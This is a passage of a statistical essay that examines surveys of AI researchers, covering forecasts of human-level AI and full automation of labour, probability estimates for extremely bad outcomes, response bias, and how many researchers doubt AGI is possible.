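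Readers also can't tell from the headline date of 2047 whether the respondents include a smaller group of disbelievers. The 2023 forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of two percentage points a year. If one respondent in ten had a curve that stayed at zero, the other nine would average 55.6% in 2047. Leaving out the disbeliever would make the date for 50% only a few years earlier.

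Another question gives slightly better evidence of how many researchers thought HLMI impossible. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Forty-four percent answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Anyone who thought HLMI impossible and knew that most colleagues didn't should have answered "a lot", as should people who expected it within a year or two. But anyone who thought it impossible and assumed that colleagues privately agreed would have answered "not much", so the share who thought it impossible could be higher than 10%.

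### The dates from 2016 to 2023

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions were identical to those in the two earlier editions, so the results can be compared. The table's FAOL date for the 2016 survey comes from the organizers' later paper and is two years earlier than the original figure.

| Edition | Replies | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap between the 50% dates |
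|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The date researchers gave for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but most of that drop was simply the six years that had passed. By 2023, one year later, the expected wait had fallen to 24 years.

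That year included the launch of ChatGPT. The organizers had also widened the survey from two venues to six, which could have changed the result, but respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest. Among those who gave years for fixed probabilities, sampling chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a large shift (*p* = 0.0001). The other question format gave a longer wait of 34 years, but this was still shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the move toward earlier dates doesn't depend on the format.

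In 2016 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and in 2023 they gave it the same chance by 2027. The 10% date was then four years away instead of nine, but it had moved two years later. Over the same period, the 50% date moved fourteen years earlier.

The organizers also estimated a date indirectly. They asked how long respondents had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If a person has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks it covered a third of the distance, the remaining two thirds would take another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years. As expected for a projection about one area at a time, this is shorter than the 24 years for every task. Three respondents answered that their area had made no progress, which would put human-level ability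 infinitely far away and require dividing by zero. The organizers replaced these zeros with a fraction smaller than a billionth, which again meant treating "never" as a very long time.

### Seventy years between two similar questions

Occupations consist of tasks, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But in 2023 respondents put the 50% date for FAOL 69 years after the one for HLMI.

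Different people answered the two questions, so the result doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. But the organizers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held about the same views. Apart from chance, the difference must come from the questions, and Grace and colleagues discuss several ways the questions might have caused it.

One difference is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents were very pessimistic. Suppose that the HLMI forecast reaches 80% by 2116. For disruption alone to lower that to the 50% that respondents gave for FAOL, they would have to think there was a 37.5% chance that a catastrophe or collapse would stop the research before it succeeded.

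The two groups were also prepared differently. People in the FAOL group first predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They were then asked to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Their answers were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). They gave a date for all occupations just after thinking about the hardest case they could find. The HLMI group was asked about "every task" without these earlier questions, and many may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones.

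Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have answered the FAOL question by predicting when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Grace and her colleagues got these two ideas from trying out the questions on researchers, but they don't know which explanation is right. A future edition of the survey could test this by giving some people the FAOL question without the list of jobs, and others the same question with the assumption about science added.

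The 69-year gap between the HLMI date of 2047 and the FAOL date of 2116 is about five times the 13-year shift in the HLMI date that attracted attention in 2023. A journalist can make human-level AI sound close or remote by choosing which date to report, and either choice would quote the survey accurately. AI Impacts conceded a similar point in 2022, when it described its own headline date as "biasedly not including" the answers about FAOL.

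A gap this large also makes it hard to treat the dates as settled beliefs. If most respondents had already worked out a view about human-level AI, mentioning surgeons and salespeople shouldn't have changed their dates by decades. The wording might also affect who answers "never". A researcher who would write "30 years" for every task might think of a priest or a prime minister when asked about every occupation, and write "never" instead. A count of the "never" answers would therefore need to separate the two questions, since the count for FAOL might well be higher without any more people believing that human-level AI is impossible.

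The FAOL date moved 28 years later in 2022 and 48 years earlier in 2023. These shifts are so large partly because the forecast probability of FAOL rises slowly. In the 2023 forecast, it takes 79 years to go from 10% to 50%, an average of half a percentage point a year. A five-point change in the mean probability therefore moves the FAOL date by about ten years, but it moves the HLMI date by only two or three because that curve is steeper. Opinions about FAOL may have changed less than the dates suggest.

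### Where respondents went to university

In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, had medians of 28 and 76 years. Many of the Asian graduates had since moved abroad, so these differences are by undergraduate background rather than by where respondents worked at the time.

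Asian and North American graduates both expected machines to be able to drive trucks in about ten years, but their estimates were ten years apart for surgery and 64 years apart for FAOL. Both groups put FAOL much later than HLMI, by 74 years among Asian graduates and 95 among North American ones, so the effect of asking about FAOL rather than HLMI is not limited to one culture.

Grace and colleagues offered no explanation for the regional difference. It persisted in 2022 and 2023, but by 2023 Asian graduates' forecasts were only 11 years earlier than those of everyone else combined. This comparison is slightly different because that group includes Europeans as well as North Americans.

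The aggregate dates can't show that more North Americans think HLMI is impossible, because groups with different shares of disbelievers can have the same 50% date. If every member of a group gives HLMI a 50% chance within 74 years, nobody in it thinks HLMI is impossible, and the group's forecast reaches 50% after 74 years. The forecast also reaches 50% after 74 years if a third of the group answers "never", perhaps because they think HLMI is impossible, and the rest give curves of the shape used above that reach 50% after 46 years.

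### Three surveys by other researchers

Other researchers put similar questions to other samples during the same period.

| Survey | Respondents | What machines would have to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, 2017 | AI experts | Reach HLMI | 2061 |
| | Robotics experts | Reach HLMI | 2065 |
| | News readers | Reach HLMI | 2039 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 90% of the tasks that people are paid to do | 2043 |
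| | The same people | 99% of those tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machine learning authors | Every task, or almost every task | 2060 |

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, repeated much of it with several colleagues in late 2019. They wrote to 2,652 researchers, and 524 (20%) took part. The date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2060, nearly the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although the 2019 definition was a little easier to satisfy.

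Zhang's team also went back to people who had answered in 2016. Most comparisons between surveys involve different groups of people, but this one could show whether individuals had changed their minds. Over three years, the panel's date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, while the dates from fresh samples did not change. The panel was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. Noise of this size would mean that people who answer the question twice don't give very consistent replies.

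Ross Gruetzemacher and his colleagues asked about percentages of paid human tasks rather than every task. Their respondents expected machines to be capable of 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50, so they expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. This fits the suspicion that people give much later dates for FAOL because the question gets them thinking about the hardest jobs. It also suggests how a very optimistic researcher could still answer "never" when asked about every task. Someone who expected machines to master 99% of human work by 2068 but never the last 1% would count as a disbeliever under AI Impacts' definition, though almost anyone else would call them an enthusiast.

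Toby Walsh compared mainstream AI experts with readers of a news website. The experts' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061. Grace and colleagues considered this very close to a figure of 2057 from their own survey, and took the agreement as a sign that their result would hold beyond machine learning. The readers' median was more than twenty years earlier, at 2039, perhaps because they knew the field mainly from its publicized successes. At conferences devoted to building AGI, by contrast, the people closest to the work had been the most optimistic about feasibility.

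For a 90% chance, Walsh reported median dates of 2109 for the AI experts, 2118 for the robotics experts and 2060 for the readers. The dates on his form stopped at 2100, so at least half of each expert group must have chosen "after 2100" or "never", but the medians don't show how many chose each.

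## 2016 to 2025: whether researchers expect good or bad results

Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers about the consequences of HLMI as well as when it would arrive, because a date alone doesn't show whether a researcher expects good or bad results. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good results were more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave at least a 5% chance to a result as bad as human extinction.

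### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The form listed these as "extremely good" (for example, rapidly growing human flourishing), "on balance good", neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). In 2023 the organizers asked everyone the question, and 2,704 people answered.

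Grace and colleagues report that nearly two thirds of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Among net optimists, who gave the two good outcomes more probability than the two bad ones, 48% gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to the extremely good one.

More than half of the respondents who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were net optimists. Of all respondents, 58% gave it at least that chance, and 33% were net optimists who did so (48% of the 68% who were net optimists).

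Baobao Zhang's team asked the same question in their 2019 survey and got 373 answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports these answers alongside the dates.

| Survey | Extremely good, median | Extremely bad, median | Gave at least 10% to extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% | |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% | 2% | |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% | 48% |
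| 2023 | 10% | 5% | 38% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good result halved, while the median for an extremely bad result stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability of an extremely bad result fell from 14% to 9%, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

### An optimist who is alarmed

Suppose two invented researchers, Ana and Ben, fill in the form as follows.

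| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Ben | 5% | 60% | 20% | 15% | 0% | 0.55 |

Ana gives good outcomes a 65% chance and bad ones 20%, so she is a net optimist. She also sees a 10% chance of something like extinction. That could frighten her, just as a 10% risk of dying in an operation can frighten a patient who expects it to succeed. She might well want years of safety research before anyone builds HLMI.

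The last column is calculated the way Zhang and colleagues summarized their respondents' answers. They counted "on balance good" as 1 and "neutral" as 0, which suggests an even scale from 2 down to −2, and they multiplied each value by its probability. Their respondents averaged 0.59, about midway between neutral and good. Ana scores as more optimistic than Ben, even though Ben sees no danger of catastrophe. On this scale, extinction is only twice as bad as a mildly bad result, and an equal chance of flourishing cancels out a chance of extinction. Many people would reject both assumptions, so a positive average doesn't show that researchers are calm.

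Researchers like Ana seem to be common. In 2023, 70% of the respondents asked about safety research said society should prioritize it more, up from 49% in 2016. The organizers chose at random which respondents to ask, so the figure should hold for the whole group. If 68% are net optimists and 70% want more safety research, at least 38% must be net optimists who want more safety research.

Another 2023 question asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Of all the questions in the series, this one comes closest to measuring whether researchers would be relieved if HLMI were far off, since those who chose slower progress would feel better if advanced AI took longer. But it covers only five years, and respondents could have been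 thinking of job losses or fake videos instead of HLMI.

### Asking about extinction directly

"Extremely bad" is vague, so the organizers also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 they used three wordings and gave each respondent one at random.

| Outcome | Assumes HLMI will exist | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
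| HLMI has an extremely bad overall impact | Yes | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | No | 5% | 47% |
| Humans fail to control advanced AI, which causes extinction or disempowerment | No | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | No | 5% | 41% |

The third row is a reason for caution in treating these numbers as measurements. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, since someone might instead use it to design a virus, for example. The probability in the third row therefore can't be higher than the one in the second, and should be lower if other routes matter. Yet respondents gave it a higher median. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but the answers don't show the expected drop. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps describing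 how the disaster happens makes it easier to imagine.

It is also unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the share may be low, because some people wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Headlines in January 2024 said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the survey did not require respondents to be that specific.

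When asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can believe this and still give extinction a 5% chance, because a risk can be real even if most people's fears about it are confused.

### What someone who thinks HLMI is impossible could answer

Thomas Dietterich declined a survey invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

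The five-outcome question asks for a conditional probability, the chance of a bad result given that HLMI exists:

P(bad result if HLMI exists) = P(HLMI exists and the result is bad) / P(HLMI exists).

Suppose a doubter thinks HLMI has a 30% chance of ever existing and, if it does, a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad result. The doubter's overall probability of such a result is only 3%, but they correctly enter 10% on the form, because the question assumes HLMI will exist. A reader who takes the 10% as the overall probability gets a figure more than three times as high as the doubter's own.

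For someone who is certain that HLMI is impossible, the formula divides by zero and has no answer. People do answer "what if" questions about things that will never happen, but they need to know what else to imagine. A researcher who thinks that no machine can understand anything without a living body could picture a machine with such a body, or one that somehow understands without it. The two might differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and the form doesn't specify which to imagine.

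Respondents apparently could not skip this question, so anyone who thought HLMI was impossible had to quit, answer as if it were possible, or enter something arbitrary such as 100% neutral. Answering as if it were possible could badly misrepresent their view. Someone who thinks HLMI can't exist, but would be a catastrophe if it did, would put most of the 100% on "extremely bad", and Grace and colleagues would count them as a net pessimist even though they expect no harm from HLMI.

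Such answers can't have changed the main result much. If 5% of respondents believed human-level AI is impossible and answered arbitrarily, the share of net optimists among everyone else would still be between 66% and 72%. The problem is serious only for anyone who wants to know what the disbelievers think.

Dietterich's objection to the assumption doesn't apply to the three questions about extinction, because none of them mentions HLMI. A respondent who doesn't believe in HLMI can sensibly answer 0%, or a higher number for harm from less capable machines. The answers to these questions were, if anything, more alarming than the answers to the question about five outcomes, so the assumption can't be the only reason for the alarming results. However, respondents saw the question about five outcomes first, and it may have influenced their later answers. Dietterich's other complaint, that mentioning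 extinction promotes the idea, applies to all four questions.

### Who replied

Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that people who do reply get less email or are keen to be heard, which would favor junior researchers. She also noted that the organizers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

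Well-cited researchers were less likely to reply, but those who did held views close to everyone else's. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% overall. Experience made more difference. Among people who had worked in their field for at least 20 years, the share was 48%. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which fits the citation figures but slightly understates the difference by experience. They could not make a similar check for the ethics conferences because they did not invite anyone on the basis of a paper published there.

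A harder problem is that people may have stayed away because of their opinions. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that researchers who aren't concerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey. Grace gives several replies in AI Impacts' FAQ:

- The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided on that basis.
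- Few people left once they saw the questions. About 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. Even if the missing people were the least worried of all, the medians would still be 5%.
- Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

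The second reply works only for 2023. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey. Grace (2017) reported in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a quarter of those who agreed to take part in 2016 never reached the question about outcomes. She wrote that "we don't know" the views of researchers who hadn't answered.

The third reply is the best of them. It shows that a group of committed worriers didn't produce the 5% median. It can't show what the other 85% of the people invited in 2023 would have answered, but simple arithmetic shows how different they would have to be. Among the 15% who replied, 58% gave the extremely bad outcome at least 5%. The median for everyone invited falls below 5% if fewer than half of them would do so, that is, if

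0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × q < 50%,

where q is the share among people who didn't reply. This happens when q is below 49%. A gap of nine percentage points between the two groups would be enough, and nobody can rule out a gap of that size. But it would take a far larger one to make the worry rare. For the share among everyone invited to fall to 25%, q would have to be 19%. The exact median is fragile, but the finding that a sizable minority of researchers take the danger seriously is not.

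Some critics also distrust AI Impacts' funding. Some of it comes from organizations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has and now treats AI as a major threat. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any funder, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the charge that money influences the results, but it doesn't address the milder suspicion that people who fear extinction are more likely to think of asking about it. On that point, Grace told Scientific American that beliefs at AI Impacts vary more than people think, and that she had written about the arguments against expecting extinction.

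### Whether to ask for predictions at all

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London reject asking AI researchers for forecasts. They argue that Grace's team treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also think that asking experts for probabilities reveals little about how varied and uncertain their views are, and leaves no room for other ways of describing a risk. Their own survey of more than 4,000 researchers asked for opinions and worries instead.

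Dietterich partly agrees. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and would rather see money go to research on each risk and benefit. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being told how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from harms happening now.

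Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be reassuring if true, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that claim. Second, nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up or restrain a technology is guessing at its benefits and harms, and Grace thinks the open guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few.

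The first reason is strong because it doesn't require the numbers to be very accurate. If 38% of respondents give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, it hardly matters for this purpose whether they should have written 3%. The second reason requires the guesses to have some accuracy, and there is less support for that. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers would respond so strongly. She points out that a person who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%.

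The complaint about hidden diversity applies more to headlines that report only the median than to the survey itself. Grace's team published a chart showing 800 individual answers side by side, ranging from near certainty of a wonderful result to near certainty of a terrible one.

The London team is right that asking researchers about extinction reveals little about how much they worry about it. When the team let researchers name the one thing about AI that worried them most, only about 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the 2023 figures, because a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about false information, which she regards as certain to spread. In Grace's survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger on the list.

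### Questions that leave out human-level AI

Several pollsters have asked about the effects of AI in general. People who think HLMI is impossible can answer these questions too, but the answers don't show what respondents expect from HLMI. In 2023 the polling company Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". According to Grace and colleagues, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% somewhat or extremely pessimistic. The optimists could include people who expect a benevolent superintelligence as well as people who are sure superintelligence will never exist.

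Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a more detailed study in 2025. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao 2022) describes the survey it used in full. In March and April 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, Bao wrote to 29,655 researchers at American institutions who had written AI-related papers, and 2,352 (8%) completed enough of the questionnaire to be counted. They rated on a seven-point scale how likely AI was to bring benefits such as better health and a stronger economy, and harms such as lost jobs and too much power for some people.

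The researchers then used a statistical method to group respondents with similar patterns of answers. The table compares the shares in the 2025 article, as O'Donovan and colleagues report them, with those in Bao's dissertation.

| Group | Expects | Scientists, 2025 article | Scientists, dissertation | Public, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 41% | 21.2% |
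| Positive | Low risks and high benefits | 20.6% | 23% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High risks and low benefits | 9.5% | 21% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Middling risks and benefits | 28.8% | 9% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low risks and low benefits | 0.2% | 6% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists resembles Ana, and its size is nearly the same in both analyses. The shares of sceptical and ambiguous scientists change by a factor of two or three, so they depend heavily on how the researchers draw the boundaries between groups. The 9.5% is therefore an unreliable estimate of the proportion of AI scientists who are sceptical of AI. These sceptics doubt only that AI will do much good. They may not doubt that it can become very capable, since AI would have to be able to do people's jobs to take them.

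Experts were more hopeful than the public in other surveys too. For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues compared American adults with 1,013 AI experts. The experts were far more positive about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs, but both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives and worried that the government would be too lax. Male experts were more optimistic than female ones. In *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026), Petrova reports a newer survey in which technical experts again gave more weight to benefits than the public did.

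Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology, or because people who expect good things from AI are more likely to make a career of it. These surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the same problem makes it hard to explain why some experts worry more than others.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Severin Field thinks much of the disagreement among experts comes from unequal knowledge. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he surveyed 111 people, most of them academic researchers in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Respondents rated how well they knew several technical terms, then how much they agreed with nine statements.

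Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks. At least a fifth agreed with both statements. Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off, while people in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own.

One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that the risks are overstated. Field suggests that some doubt about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

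The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. With 111 people, the margin of error runs from about −0.05 to −0.40. A more striking result comes from a very small group. Only about 26 people knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), and 15% of them, or about four people, thought we can always turn AI off, against 41% of the rest.

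About ten of the 111 were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship program that Field belonged to. They know these terms because of their work, and they presumably chose the work because they were worried. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and familiarity varied about as much as opinion did, this small group could produce a correlation of nearly −0.2 even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the rest.

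Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. Three texts were about the dangers of advanced technology, including an argument from Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The ratings hardly changed, and the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant, which is some evidence that ignorance isn't the main reason for low concern. However, one short text is a weak way to change opinions, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

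The limits Field lists for his study include the small sample, a response rate of roughly 10%, and the possibility that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to reply. Field did not ask respondents whether AGI is possible. The closest statement in his survey was that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 27% agreed. In a free-text answer, one respondent wrote that neural techniques could never produce AGI, a claim about only one family of methods.

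## 2022 to 2025: asking researchers what they believe instead of when

A researcher may have a firm opinion about whether AGI is coming but none about the year. Several studies between 2022 and 2025 therefore omitted dates, or treated them as secondary, and asked researchers whether they agreed with statements about AGI or why they doubted it. Four of them produced figures that a writer could quote as the share of researchers who don't believe in AGI: 22%, 24%, 43% and 76%. These figures come from different questions, and none of them is the share who think human-level AI is impossible.

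### What language researchers think, and what they think their colleagues think

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked respondents whether they agreed with statements on disputed issues and what percentage of their colleagues would agree. They took this idea from surveys of philosophers and hoped to correct researchers' mistaken beliefs about their own field. For example, a young researcher may avoid a good topic because they wrongly think reviewers look down on it.

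The survey was open to anyone, and 480 people completed it. The published results cover the 327 who had written at least two papers for the main NLP venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people met that condition, so roughly one in twenty took part. Of the respondents, 37% had heard of the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's scientific society.

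Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no middle option. They could also answer that a question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to say. The percentages below exclude these answers, which made up less than a fifth of the total for every statement.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI's development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | About right |
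| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | About right |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Some model trained on images and other data as well could understand language | 67% | |
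| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

Michael and his colleagues left AGI undefined because they expected some respondents to object to any definition. They told respondents to use the term in whatever way they thought the field should use it. Two researchers with the same expectations about future machines could therefore disagree about AGI if, for instance, only one of them thought it had to be conscious.

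The 43% who didn't see recent models as significant steps toward AGI may have had different reasons. Some may have thought that AGI was possible but that these models wouldn't lead to it, others that the progress was too small to be significant, and others that AGI was impossible.

The answers to the two AGI statements together give a somewhat better upper limit on the share who think AGI is impossible. Among people who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% also saw progress toward it, compared with 37% of everyone else. So about 63% of the 42% who rejected the first statement also rejected the second, or 26% of those who took a side. Someone convinced that AGI is impossible has little reason to accept either statement, so the people with that view were probably all in this 26% or among those who declined to take a side. The 26% also includes anyone who thought AGI possible but centuries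 away.

The statements about understanding language are closer to a question about possibility, because they concern what some model *could* do with enough data and computing power. A third of respondents denied that even a generative model trained on images and other data could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", but this denial doesn't cover other types of AI system. Michael and his colleagues also didn't define "understand". A person who thinks understanding requires consciousness might deny it to a machine that did every job better than people do, even though that machine would count as HLMI.

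Sixty-one percent of American respondents thought a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31% of European respondents. The published figures imply that about 37% of all respondents outside the United States agreed. If Americans had made up 35% of the sample, as they do of the ACL's members, and nothing else had changed, overall agreement would have been about 45% instead of 51%.

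### A belief that researchers wrongly attributed to each other

The survey's largest gap between guessed and actual agreement concerned scaling, which means making existing systems bigger and giving them more data and computing power. Respondents were given a strong statement, that with any resources that could exist this century, established techniques would be enough to solve any important real-world problem in NLP. The average guess was that 47% would agree, and 17% did.

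The way the guesses were recorded can't explain the gap. Respondents chose among five brackets, and Michael and colleagues counted each guess as the midpoint of its bracket. If everyone had chosen the correct bracket, 0 to 20%, the average guess would have been 10%, which is below the true figure. Respondents thought that almost three times as many people believed in scaling as actually did. They probably judged by the most prominent voices, at a time when companies were announcing ever larger models.

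People who felt sure of their guesses were no more accurate. Those who called themselves "completely confident" were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

Such mistakes make it harder to interpret the 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues, in which 10% of respondents said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about when HLMI would exist. That answer shows that a respondent's opinion is unusual only if the respondent knows what the typical researcher thinks. The NLP researchers knew fairly well that their field was divided on the two AGI statements, but a sceptic about scaling could easily have thought that only half the field agreed with them, when 83% did.

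Many of the researchers who doubted that present techniques would be enough still thought the field was getting closer to AGI. Since 83% rejected the claim about scaling and 57% saw recent models as significant steps toward AGI, at least about 40% must have done both. That minimum may be off by a few points because slightly different people took a side on each statement.

Twenty-three percent of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution but didn't think AGI should be a priority. Large majorities said that NLP research had been good for the world and would continue to be, although more than a third thought decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. Several respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have agreed to something milder. Others objected that AI systems don't make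 decisions, because people choose the data and design and how the systems are used.

### Is AGI inevitable?

O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team that rejected forecasting surveys, asked researchers how far they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Fifty-one percent agreed or strongly agreed, 24% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25% chose neither. Like Michael's team, they did not define AGI, and they warned that the answers depend on what each respondent took the term to mean.

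The 24% who disagreed that AGI is inevitable may still think it possible, though they are the respondents a reader is most likely to count as disbelievers. Calling something inevitable means claiming that nothing will stop it. A researcher who expects AGI within ten years but thinks governments could still prevent it should disagree. So should one who thinks a war or a shortage of money might end the research, or one who dislikes the idea that any technology is beyond human control. All ten researchers in the invented poll of 2026 could consistently disagree, though only two of them thought human-level AI impossible.

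Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible must also think it isn't inevitable, so in principle the 24% includes everyone with that view, and their true share could be anywhere below that. It might also be higher, because someone who considers AGI a meaningless term might choose "neither", just as some of the NLP researchers called questions ill-posed, and still tell an interviewer that nobody will ever build such a thing.

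The 51% who think AGI is inevitable are easier to interpret. Whatever they meant by AGI, they can't also think it is impossible. About half of the sample therefore rejected the view that AGI is impossible, and they made a stronger claim than that it is possible.

The choice of word fits the interests of O'Donovan and his colleagues, who study the relationship between science and society and wanted to know whether researchers think people can still choose AI's direction. The summary of their full report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research" among its main findings. The survey result, with 51% agreeing and 49% not, equally supports another finding on the list, that researchers don't all share the same view.

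### How many people answered

The London survey is the largest of its kind, but the paper's response rate of 7.6% overstates participation. The team collected 165,226 names from AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random selection of those researchers. The team ran the survey from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and offered respondents no payment.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
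|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

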